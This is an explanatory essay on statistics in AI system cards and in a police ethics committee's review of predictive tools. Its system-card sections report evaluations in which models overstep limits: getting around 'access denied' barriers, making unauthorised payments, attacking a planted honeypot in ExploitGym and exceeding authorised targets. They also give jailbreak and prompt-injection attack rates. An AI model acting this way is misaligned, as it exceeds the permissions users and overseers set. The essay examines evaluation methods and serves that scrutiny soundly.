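A model's score can fall because the test improved, so an overseer who rewards the highest percentage will encourage laboratories to keep easy questions. Hard prompts can also make a new model look like an improvement when it isn't. If an old and a new model are equally good, each failing on a random 5% of prompts, and the laboratory builds its test from the old model's failures, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 95%.

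OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem. Its fixed jailbreak test uses prompts designed to break earlier models, so the company describes those models' lower scores as expected. As a partial remedy, half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. This tests whether the new model can resist an attacker it wasn't trained against, but the new model still has the advantage of facing attacks aimed at its predecessors. In September, Anthropic instead left out models that Gray Swan's competitors had targeted, since those models typically do worse on the resulting attacks.

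Hard tests are good for comparing models, but estimating how often users encounter harm requires a sample of ordinary use. The laboratories have some figures from real use, such as Anthropic's report that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, but that rate combines correct and mistaken triggers. To get a false positive rate, Anthropic would have to check a sample of the sessions and separate the two.

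### Errors by the grader

Every one of these rates also depends on the grader being right. In the Opus 5 test, the grader judged 3.66% of responses to harmful prompts to be harmful. Suppose it wrongly flags a share f of the acceptable responses and misses a share m of the harmful ones. If the true harmful share is t, then

measured share = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × f

Solving for t shows how much the answer could change:

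| Acceptable responses wrongly flagged | Harmful responses missed | True harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 0% | 30% | 5.2% |

These error rates are invented, but a grader that is wrong 3% of the time would be a decent one. Anthropic's printed margin of 0.16 percentage points doesn't cover grader error, and a larger test wouldn't remove it.

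Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as "deliberately conservative". In one example, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to make injecting safer. Many responses that the grader flagged discouraged drug use. Overseers would disagree about whether such responses are failures, so the 94.67% harmless rate for Fable 5.1 partly reflects what Anthropic chose to count as harmful.

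Scores can also change when the model stays the same. In July, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.51% for Fable 5 on claude.ai, with a margin of 0.14 points. In September it reported 99.54% for the same model, a drop of about two-thirds in measured failures. Over the same period, Opus 5's measured refusal rate for malicious coding requests fell from 89.0% to 83.6%. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to its evaluations. Because it reruns older models on the updated tests, comparisons within a card are reasonably safe, but comparisons between cards are much riskier.

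Models sometimes grade their own attempts, as in Anthropic's September results on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The model must first capture a secret code, which a program can verify. A judge then decides whether the attack used the intended flaw, and in these results the judge was always the model under test. The benchmark's developers had checked this kind of judging against expert-audited cases, and the secret code limits the effect of a biased judge, but using a different model as judge would still be better.

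Mistakes in running a test can also make published figures wrong. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed. Anthropic disclosed and corrected the error in September. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, after finding that it had configured the test wrongly. An overseer who copied the original figures into a report would need to know about the corrections.

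A laboratory could measure grader error fairly cheaply by having experts grade a random sample of responses, including ones the automatic grader had passed. It could then publish how often the grader passed responses that the experts failed, and how often it did the reverse. Anthropic's policy experts already read transcripts in each subject area, but they use them to describe the model's behaviour. In explaining their tests of harmful requests, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states how often the grader is wrong.

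### Three cards side by side

| | Claude Opus 5, July | Claude Fable 5.1, September | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to harmful prompts | 96.34% harmless | 94.67% harmless | Safe completion rate by category |
| Over-refusal | 0.09% | 0% | Chart of safety against helpfulness |
| Margins of error | On both rates | On the harmless rate | On the fixed jailbreak test |
| Extra safeguards in the harmful-prompt test | Off | Off | Off |
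| Prompt injection, 15 attempts | 2.0% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Attacks in that test | 1,130 | 1,804 | 1,810 |
| Safeguards in that test | Off | General classifiers on, injection defences off | On |
| Grader error for harmful prompts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI was right to plot safety and helpfulness together, and its chart shows that Astra improved on both compared with earlier models. But readers could more easily check and quote a printed over-refusal rate with its number of prompts.

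The 1.0% for Fable 5.1 is based on very few successful attacks. Anthropic reports one in 1,653 runs that an older model answered and four in 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Five successes in 7,124 runs is impressive, but two or three more would have changed the rate noticeably.

Anthropic also gives a 15-attempt rate of 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the lowest of any non-Anthropic model in the September comparison. An overseer cannot tell from one result in a competitor's card how often Gemini refuses harmless requests, which Google is better placed to report. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and its card again covers harmlessness and prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

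### Launch announcements

Most people who hear about a new model read at most the announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The opening gives scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100%, all for capability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also opens with feats of engineering, physics and mathematics, and covers safety in a separate section further down.

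OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the same day as the company's announcement, describes Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks and prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no attack success rate or over-refusal rate. It does include bad news, including that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, and it links to the full system card.

The card supports most of the comparisons, but its wording gives a different impression from its figures. The overview describes Astra as "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries". In one of the tests behind this claim, models doing office work met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs, which is a big improvement on 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol but still nearly one run in five. OpenAI notes that most of the situations were low-stakes and that the test ran without controls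 that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts.

The size of an improvement can also depend on the setup. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, the model could make a purchase or payment that nobody had authorised:

| Unauthorised transactions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without a policy on asking for confirmation | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| With the policy, the default for users | 7.4% | 4.3% |

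Astra's rate is less than a fifth of its predecessor's without the policy and more than half with it. Both rows come from adversarial tasks, so neither predicts how often a customer's agent will spend money without permission. But the row with the policy is the relevant one for a customer deciding whether to upgrade, because it matches the product they would use.

The executive summary of Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 is also more favorable than the card's results table. It describes the model's harmless response rates as "high", although on the API they were the lowest of the five models compared. Anthropic acknowledges the gap next to the table, 50 pages later.

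## Zero failures and missing margins of error

Some system cards report results with no failures. Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to every harmful prompt in Anthropic's child safety test, and OpenAI saw no attacks by GPT-6 Astra in a test where the model's predecessor attacked more than half the time. A test without failures is good evidence of a low failure rate, but how low a rate it can support depends on the number of trials. Neither company gives that number in the text beside these results.

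### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, the same expression that describes a model surviving repeated attacks. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a test, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

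p ≈ 3 ÷ n

When a system has no failures in n trials, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a failure.

| Trials, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
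| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |

The last column assumes a million uses of the kind tested. It is a worst case, and the true number could be zero. (A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n.)

The rule works for any system. At the port of Holyhead, for example, there were no incorrect alerts from 2,038 faces. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15%, which is above the College of Policing's 0.1% ceiling.

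### 100.00% on child safety

Anthropic's results for single child safety prompts, on the API without a system prompt, look like this:

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.00% | 0.15% (± 0.10%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.95% (± 0.05%) | 0.63% (± 0.22%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 0.00% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 100% | 0.00% |
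| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 0.44% (± 0.18%) |

Every rate has a margin of error except those at exactly 0% or 100%. The usual formula probably explains the gaps. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it for a score s on n yes-or-no questions:

standard error = √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

95% interval = s ± 1.96 × standard error

When s is 1, the term 1 − s is zero, so the interval has no width whether the test had 20 prompts or 20,000. Leaving the margin blank is better than printing "± 0.00%", but a reader could easily take the blank to mean the 100.00% is the most certain figure in the table.

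The formula can also give impossible ranges near 0% and 100%. In longer child safety conversations on claude.ai, Opus 5 behaved appropriately 99% of the time (± 2%), a range that extends to 101%. Fable 5's refusal rate there was 0.12% (± 0.15%), a range that extends below zero.

An exact interval avoids this by using the probability of each possible number of failures. Its upper limit is the failure rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing that few failures or fewer, and its lower limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or more. For one failure in 20 trials, the usual formula gives a failure rate between −4.6% and 14.6%, while the exact interval runs from 0.1% to 24.9%. With no failures in 20 trials, the exact interval is 0% to 16.8%. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites a 2025 position paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova that advises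 against the usual formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Anthropic doesn't print the number of prompts with these tables or define the "±", but both can be roughly worked out. For yes-or-no results, the standard error can't be larger than the failure rate, so the "±" in Fable 5's 0.12% ± 0.15% is probably a 95% interval. If so, Sonnet 5's 99.95% ± 0.05% works out to about 7,700 responses, although rounding means the number could be anywhere from 6,000 to 10,000.

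If Opus 5 faced a test of the same size, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.04% on its failure rate for such prompts. That is a strong result, but readers couldn't see how strong because Anthropic didn't publish the number of prompts. It also doesn't show that Opus 5 is safer than Sonnet 5, whose 99.95% amounts to about four failures. If the two models were equally safe, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four failures came from Sonnet 5.

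### Zero attacks on a honeypot

OpenAI tested whether Astra would cheat on ExploitGym, where a model has to capture a secret code by attacking a software flaw. For some of the hardest problems, the company planted a second code in the infrastructure around the task. A well-behaved model should leave this "honeypot" alone, however often its legitimate attempts fail. OpenAI developed the test after an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which difficult ExploitGym problems played a central part.

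At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time. Chance can't explain a difference this large. Even in a test of ten runs, a model that attacked 55.4% of the time would make no attacks in only about one in 3,000 tests.

Astra's own rate is less certain. The card's text does not give the number of runs behind the honeypot result, but a separate analysis of the same test in the card reports that Astra "arguably" tried to contact other AI agents in 0.2% of cases. A rate that rounds to 0.2% requires at least 400 cases. If the honeypot result covers 400 independent runs, the upper bound on Astra's attack rate is about 0.75%. Repeated runs on the same few problems are not fully independent, so the true bound is probably higher.

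The card warns that the zero result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real settings, because the test covered only two planted services during unusually hard tasks. The OpenAI launch page gives the figure without this caution beside it. Near the top, the page tells readers that they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment", then immediately states that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and that Astra "did this in 0% of cases". OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations on 9 September, six days after the launch.

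The launch page also reports that Astra "never attempted" to get around a denial by Auto-review, a second model that blocks unsafe commands. On a related benchmark, the page's table gives failure rates of 0.00% for Astra and 0.29% for Sol. Without the counts, readers can't tell whether Sol's rate means one failure in about 345 runs, which would be weak evidence of a difference between the models, or 29 in 10,000, which would be convincing evidence.

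In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases without a policy on asking for confirmation and in 0.3% with the policy. Astra's true rate is probably a little above zero in both setups, and no disruptions happened to occur in the test without the policy. The policy itself is unlikely to have caused the disruptions.

Some test runs also give the model little opportunity to fail. OpenAI showed Astra a simulated message board full of improper instructions and saw no misaligned actions, but Astra engaged with the board in only 27% of runs. If there were 100 runs, Astra would have engaged in 27 of them, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3% per run but about 11% per engagement. The rate per engagement is more relevant for a product that has to read and answer messages.

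### One standard error or two

An error bar can show one standard error or a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide. For a large test, a bar extending one standard error either side of the measured rate has only about a 68% chance of containing the true rate. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) argues that readers treat both kinds of bar as near certainty. He writes that when AI laboratories plot error bars at all, they mostly plot standard errors, often without a label. He gives METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, as a good example because it labels its bars as 95% intervals.

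Suppose two models score 80% and 84% on separate sets of 500 questions. Error bars of one standard error run from 78.2% to 81.8% and from 82.4% to 85.6%, so they don't overlap. The 95% intervals run from 76.5% to 83.5% and from 80.8% to 87.2%, so they do. The difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.10), but overlapping 95% intervals don't prove that. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which removes much of the noise caused by differences in question difficulty.

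### Prompts that are related

All these formulas treat each prompt as a separate piece of evidence. But if a model handles a prompt safely in English, it will probably handle the French translation safely too, so the second response adds less information than the first. Statisticians call such a group of related items a cluster. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for clusters:

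| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of clustered to simple standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

The last column, the effective sample size, is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio. Because DROP has many questions about each passage of text, its 9,622 questions give only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones.

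Anthropic ran its child safety prompts in seven languages, and its API results combine runs with and without thinking. If the languages are translations of the same prompts, the 7,700 responses could come from as few as 550 distinct prompts. In the worst case, where the 14 versions of a prompt always succeed or fail together, the upper bound on Opus 5's failure rate rises from 0.04% to 0.55%. Sonnet 5's roughly four failures suggest that the versions don't always fail together, so the right upper bound is probably between the two. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions, which would let readers check how many prompts were distinct.

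Ignoring clusters is one way to make margins of error too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The correct margins would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the reported ones.

### Errors that no margin covers

Opus 5 scored 100.00% on single prompts but 86% (± 4%) when Anthropic tested longer child safety conversations on the API. No confidence interval around the first figure would have included the second. An interval accounts for chance variation in which prompts are drawn from a source, but not for kinds of use that the source doesn't contain.

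*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), draws a related distinction. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the fixed questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because it includes the chance variation in which questions ended up in the test. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Overseers almost always care about generalized accuracy, since the public will also use prompts that the laboratory didn't test.

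NIST demonstrated its methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. One method, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. It often gives narrower intervals from the same data but requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions similar to those in the test. Long conversations are a different population from single prompts, so a better statistical model of the single prompts wouldn't have predicted the 86%.

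Test builders seldom draw a random sample of the population they care about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers introducing language model benchmarks and found that 7.0% relied on random sampling alone. Another 12.3% used only material that was easy to obtain.

Grading errors also affect a result of zero. If the grader catches only half of the harmful responses, the upper bound on the true rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

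### How often evaluations report uncertainty

Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These were conference papers, not system cards. They date from 2018 to 2024, so nearly all of them came before Miller's advice, and the figure may well be higher now.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent survey, collected 101,955 published results and looked for the details needed to rerun each test, such as the limit on response length. At least one detail was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The survey did not count missing margins of error, but it shows how much variation such margins can leave out. In 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model, the scores differed by more than the survey's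 5% threshold. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error, but different test settings probably account for many.

Laboratories may already have the margins they don't publish. Ted Sanders, an OpenAI employee, wrote in a blog comment quoted in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) that the company "of course" measures error bars internally. He blamed their absence from publications on "bad historical convention and laziness" and on writing for a worldwide audience. He also pointed out that with 150 questions on three topics, each answered ten times, the sample size could be 3, 150 or 1,500, and anyone publishing an error bar has to make clear which one it uses. Printing all three numbers would solve this. If Sanders's account still holds, OpenAI could easily supply its margins to an overseer who asked.

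### The official advice

NIST has also drafted practical guidance, AI 800-2, for people who run automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses technical staff. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that it recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and avoiding claims that go beyond what the benchmark measured. OpenAI follows the second recommendation in its caution about the honeypot but not on its launch page.

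*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, requires at least a measure of uncertainty, with the confidence level stated for any interval. An undefined "±" would not meet this minimum. Full credit also requires the number of runs.

In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs asked NIST to go further. They recommend running each task several times (they used five) and reporting how much the results vary, because a single run can't establish that a model is reliable. Tightening the bound from the rule of three would take more prompts, though, because repeated answers to the same prompt aren't independent and would do little to narrow it.

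The researchers also want reports to include the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because an ordinary accuracy score counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. An upper bound of 150 failures in a million uses has the same limitation, since that rate would be excellent for formatting mistakes but alarming for deleted databases.

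## How oversight bodies read and question the figures

In November 2019, the ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police considered a tool for predicting who would commit serious violence. An early slide gave its precision as 73%. Members could work out from tables of counts in later slides that the tool missed about 94% of the future offenders in the West Midlands. The minutes record questions about precision but don't mention the share of offenders missed.

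The committee advises the chief constable and the elected police and crime commissioner (PCC), who oversees the force. *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022), by the committee's chair, describes it as the first of its kind in UK policing. The PCC's office publishes the committee's papers and minutes, so outsiders can follow a figure from its first presentation to the final decision.

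### The 73% and the people missed

The National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS) was a Home Office project that West Midlands Police led for several forces, with staff from the consultancy Accenture. Its tool scored people already in police records on how likely they were to commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years.

The team removed everyone whose recorded crimes fell below a severity score of 128, which halved the number of people. It then trained a model on records from before 2014, using more than 20 indicators such as age, arrests, links to other people and mentions of "knife" in intelligence reports. The team tested the model by scoring people with crimes recorded in 2014 and 2015 and checking who was later charged.

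National Data Analytics Solution's *NDAS An overview* (2019), the slides for the meeting, gave results at several thresholds. The last column below comes from subtracting the correct flags from the total number of offenders on the slides:

| Force and threshold | People flagged | Later charged | Not charged | Precision | Offenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands, 60% | 2,016 | 371 | 1,645 | 18.4% | 946 of 1,317 |
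| West Midlands, 70% | 705 | 240 | 465 | 34.0% | 1,077 of 1,317 |
| West Midlands, 80% | 200 | 101 | 99 | 50.5% | 1,216 of 1,317 |
| West Midlands, 82% | 136 | 74 | 62 | 54.4% | 1,243 of 1,317 |
| West Yorkshire, 50% | 1,187 | 183 | 1,004 | 15.4% | 598 of 781 |
| West Yorkshire, 70% | 134 | 99 | 35 | 73.9% | 682 of 781 |

The 73% came from another force's data, at the strictest threshold shown. The slides also gave the sensitivity, labelled "recall", as 6.1% for the West Midlands and 14.4% for West Yorkshire. The West Yorkshire figure leaves out 94 offenders whom the team had removed before scoring anyone, and including them lowers it to 12.7%. Counting all 1,317 offenders lowers the West Midlands figure to 5.6%.

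National Data Analytics Solution's written briefing, *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), gave members less information than the slides did. It followed a standard form with a question about whether the "percentage of false positive/negatives" could be justified. The team answered that precision was the "primary metric", reported it as 54% and 74% for the two forces, and argued that the false positives were justified because nobody can predict crime with full accuracy. The team gave no figure for false negatives, although the question covered them.

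The low sensitivity is partly a result of the list's short length. Superintendent Nick Dale, who presented the tool, said that a force might struggle to work with more than 100 to 150 people, so the team had set the threshold to produce a list of that length. Even a perfect list of 136 names would have missed about 90% of the 1,317 offenders. But anyone who hoped the tool would noticeably reduce serious violence needed to know that it could reach only about one in 18 future offenders.

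### What the members asked

Members focused on the 54%. According to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2019), they agreed almost unanimously that it "seemed very low" and cast serious doubt on the model's usefulness.

Dale rightly replied that about 1,300 of 2.4 million people, or roughly 0.05%, had gone on to commit such an offence, so somebody on the list was about 1,000 times as likely to do so as a person picked at random from the records. A precision of 54% is very high for something so rare. But he went too far in saying that the police could be confident that more than half of the list would offend. With 74 correct out of 136, the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 63%, which includes values below half.

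The members then asked, more usefully, how many of these people the police already considered high-risk. A list of people the police already know about adds little, however precise it is. Dale said the team had not yet finished a full review of the people on the list.

Members also asked whether agencies would concentrate on the people flagged and miss opportunities to help others. Dale accepted that risk, but the minutes record no figure for it. In its recommendations, the committee asked for more work on "the inaccuracies which include true positives and false positives". True positives are correct predictions, so the committee may have meant false negatives. As written, the request didn't oblige the team to report them.

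The two sides also disagreed about the harm a false positive does. The briefing predicted "minimal impact on individual rights", because officers would treat the score as one piece of information among several. The committee warned that an intervention based on a false positive could be very harmful. Of the 62 people wrongly flagged in the West Midlands, 8 were later suspected of serious violence but not charged, 53 were involved in other crimes and one had no further criminal activity. "Involved" is a broad word, so these figures don't show that nearly all 62 were offenders. The slides list at most 18 of the 28 people in the equivalent West Yorkshire group as the offender.

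The committee voted unanimously to ask for more information before giving advice. It wanted a comparison with existing methods and an independent review that included a data scientist.

### The coding error

The team itself found the biggest problem, a coding error in the definition of the training data, while preparing the tool for use. National Data Analytics Solution (2020) reported to the committee in March 2020 that the error made the project "unviable" in its existing form. With the data available, the team could not identify people before their first gun or knife offence "with any degree of precision".

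The two-paragraph update did not explain the error further or give corrected figures for the 54% and 73%. It said that the investment had been "well worthwhile" and that early results from alternative approaches looked positive.

Better questions about error rates might not have exposed this fault. If the same mistake affected the test data, precision and sensitivity would both have been wrong, but the counts would still have added up. An earlier internal review had not reported the fault. The reviewer came from the company delivering the project but was not involved in it, and suggested other modelling methods and a different balance of training cases. Finding the fault required checking the code and the data, which a committee can't do from slides. It can only insist that someone independent does so, as this committee had in November.

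In written responses, one member called the error a "stark reminder" of the risk of acting against people with no reasonable basis, but praised the team for evaluating its own work. Another asked why the team was exploring alternatives before working out why the first model had failed, and whether police data lacked the information needed to predict violence.

### A miss rate of 17% or 39%

At the same time, the committee was considering another NDAS tool, which searched police reports for signs of modern slavery. Members had asked how often its keywords produced false positives. This time the team gave rates from a manual check of test cases: 1.82% false positives, 93.5% precision, 17.02% false negatives and 60.6% recall.

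These figures are consistent only if the 1.82% and the 17.02% are shares of all the test cases. Per 1,000 cases, they work out to:

| | Modern slavery | Not modern slavery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 262 | 18 | 280 |
| Not flagged | 170 | 550 | 720 |
| Total | 432 | 568 | 1,000 |

The tool therefore missed 170 of the 432 real cases (39%). The team had also described the 1.82% figure as the share of identified cases that were false, but that share was 6.5% (18 of 280).

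One committee member correctly took the recall to mean that the tool would find about 60 of every 100 modern slavery cases and miss a considerable number, and warned against replacing other methods with it. West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee* (2020) gives the team's reply that the "actual" share of cases the model failed to identify was 17.02%. This mistaken correction made the share of missed cases look less than half as large as it was.

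The same member suggested a remedy, borrowed from an article on face recognition by the statisticians Spiegelhalter and McConway. Presenters should avoid terms like "false positive" and describe what they would expect to happen in a group of people of a stated size. The team protested that recall and precision were the statistical standard, but offered a format that the committee then adopted. For the violence tool at its strictest West Midlands threshold, it would have read roughly like this:

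- Out of a population of 2,427,693 people, we would expect to identify 136 as future offenders.
- Of those people, 62 will have been falsely identified.
- There will be another 1,243 future offenders whom the model will not identify.

Readers can understand the last line of the form without knowing what recall means, and they can see when a presenter has left it out.

The team also reported a "0% false positive rate" after a review of 100 cases the police had not labelled as modern slavery found no false positives. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 3%. The tool had flagged about 15,000 such reports in the West Midlands. If the 100 cases were a fair sample of these, up to 450 of the flags could have been wrong, which would still be a good result. The committee supported the tool with minor amendments and asked the team to tell decision-makers about its potential error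 rate.

### Rejection in July 2020

The violence tool came back in July in a very different form. It now listed the 100 people at highest risk and helped forces prioritise their own lists. Dale told members that early results showed better precision than the force's original decisions. Members had asked for this comparison in November, but West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2020) record no precision figures for the tool or the force's decisions. One member said the accuracy of individual predictions was "clearly very low".

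Another member complained that the committee had raised the same concerns from the start and that the project seemed to be "pushed forward no matter what". Several others agreed. The committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project. It said the team had not explained why the accuracy was sufficient, how the model improved on current practice or how it would protect young people from unjust interventions.

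A later briefing by National Data Analytics Solution, for a different violence tool, described the original as "paused due to the inclusion of predictive analytics". Its account of the original mentioned neither the coding error nor the advice to reject. Funding for the project ended on 30 September 2022, and staff deleted its data the following month, according to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 09.11.22* (2023). By then the modern slavery tool had gone into use, but the minutes list no use of the violence tool. The committee probably helped to stop the tool, though the team's own discovery of the coding error had already removed the reason to use the first version.

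### Later cases before the same panel

In June 2024, the force's data laboratory asked to add information about suspects to a tool that scores offenders by the harm they cause. The tool had previously used only data on people who had been charged. The presenter described two cases in which the extra data would have produced a higher score and might have prompted earlier action. A member asked how often this would happen. The presenter said it was difficult to say because checking each case took so many resources, but that suspect data "often" led to earlier identification.

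The committee had asked for a case study, and concrete examples help people understand a tool, but they can't show how common such cases are. The same was true of the gunshot recordings that ShotSpotter's maker chose for New York. The laboratory could have picked 50 high-scoring people at random and counted how many later caused serious harm. West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024) record no request for such a sample. Members spent more time discussing whether scoring people who had never been charged conflicted with the presumption of innocence. Two members refused on ethical grounds to approve the project, and the committee asked for more information.

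The panel, since renamed, raised error rates more directly when reviewing an algorithm that estimates whether stalking offenders and victims will be involved in serious crime. West Midlands PCC's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes concern about possible "high numbers of false negatives/positives". The panel told the developers to return after further work. Members now ask about misses as well as false alarms, but the report gives no numbers for either.

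The same report credits an AI chatbot for non-emergency calls with helping the force become one of the best in the country at answering calls. It does not give the number of callers the chatbot misunderstood. The panel's concerns led to improvements, including a way for callers to reach a human, but the commissioner's board still needs that number.

The main study of the committee's influence is *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024), which includes 26 interviews. Two of its authors sat on the committee. According to Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible with an independent data ethics advisory*, Oswald led the project while other members of the team did the interviews and analysis. That helps, but a study led by the committee's chair is still weaker evidence of the committee's influence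 than one by outsiders. One of the study's practical findings is that meetings need enough time for members to understand technical details.

### Experiments with doctors and lawyers

The confusion over the modern slavery figures is common, even among professionals who work with error rates. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978), in *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, questioned 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals. They described a disease that one person in 1,000 has and a test with a false positive rate of 5%, and asked for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. Even if the test catches every real case, it produces about 50 false positives for each true positive, so the answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 got it right, while 27 answered 95%, apparently because they took the 5% to be the share of positive results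 that are wrong.

Counts of people make this easier. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, gave 48 doctors four diagnostic problems, two with percentages and two with counts. The doctors solved 10% of the problems with percentages and 46% of those with counts. In *Communicating Statistical Information* (2000), Hoffrage, Lindsey and colleagues reported a similar test with DNA evidence. Among 27 legal professionals, correct answers rose from 13% to 68%, though the size of the improvement is uncertain because the group was small. Both results support the format that the West Midlands committee adopted, but the doctors still got more than half the problems wrong when they used counts.

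Describing the same result as a success or a failure can also change a decision. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked doctors to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery had better long-term results but killed 10% of patients in the short term. When the doctors read the share of patients who survived, 84% chose surgery, compared with 50% when they read the same results as the share who died.

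An overseer who reads "97% accurate" may therefore be more willing to approve a system than one who reads that it is wrong three times in 100. But these experiments tested individuals on invented cases. Committee members can discuss a figure, question the presenter and send the paper back. This may correct some mistakes, but a confident member may also persuade the others to accept a wrong reading. None of the four experiments tested people who approve police technology or AI systems, so it is unknown how large these effects are among actual overseers.

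### Incentives on both sides

The NDAS team chose the primary metric, the threshold and the force whose result appeared first. It had reason to favour precision, because officers' time was limited and wrongly flagging someone could do harm. It also had a tool to launch, and reporting 73% precision supported the launch better than reporting that the tool finds 6% of future offenders. The team did not conceal the lower figure, which was in the slides, but members had to know which of the many numbers to ask about.

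The committee's members had little time to work that out. In July 2020, they considered eight projects in a meeting of two and a half hours with a ten-minute break, which left about 17 minutes for each. Members asked for fewer projects and for explanations that a lay reader could understand. Four years later, one member was still asking to receive papers two weeks before the meeting.

Asking for more information also usually delays a project until another meeting, and its supporters can argue that people will come to harm in the meantime. In 2024, when members were divided over the suspect data, the committee offered to hold an extra meeting "so as to not delay further". A member who asks for a miss rate that nobody has measured may be asking for months of work. If the project goes ahead without that figure, any missed cases will be hard to trace back to the meeting.

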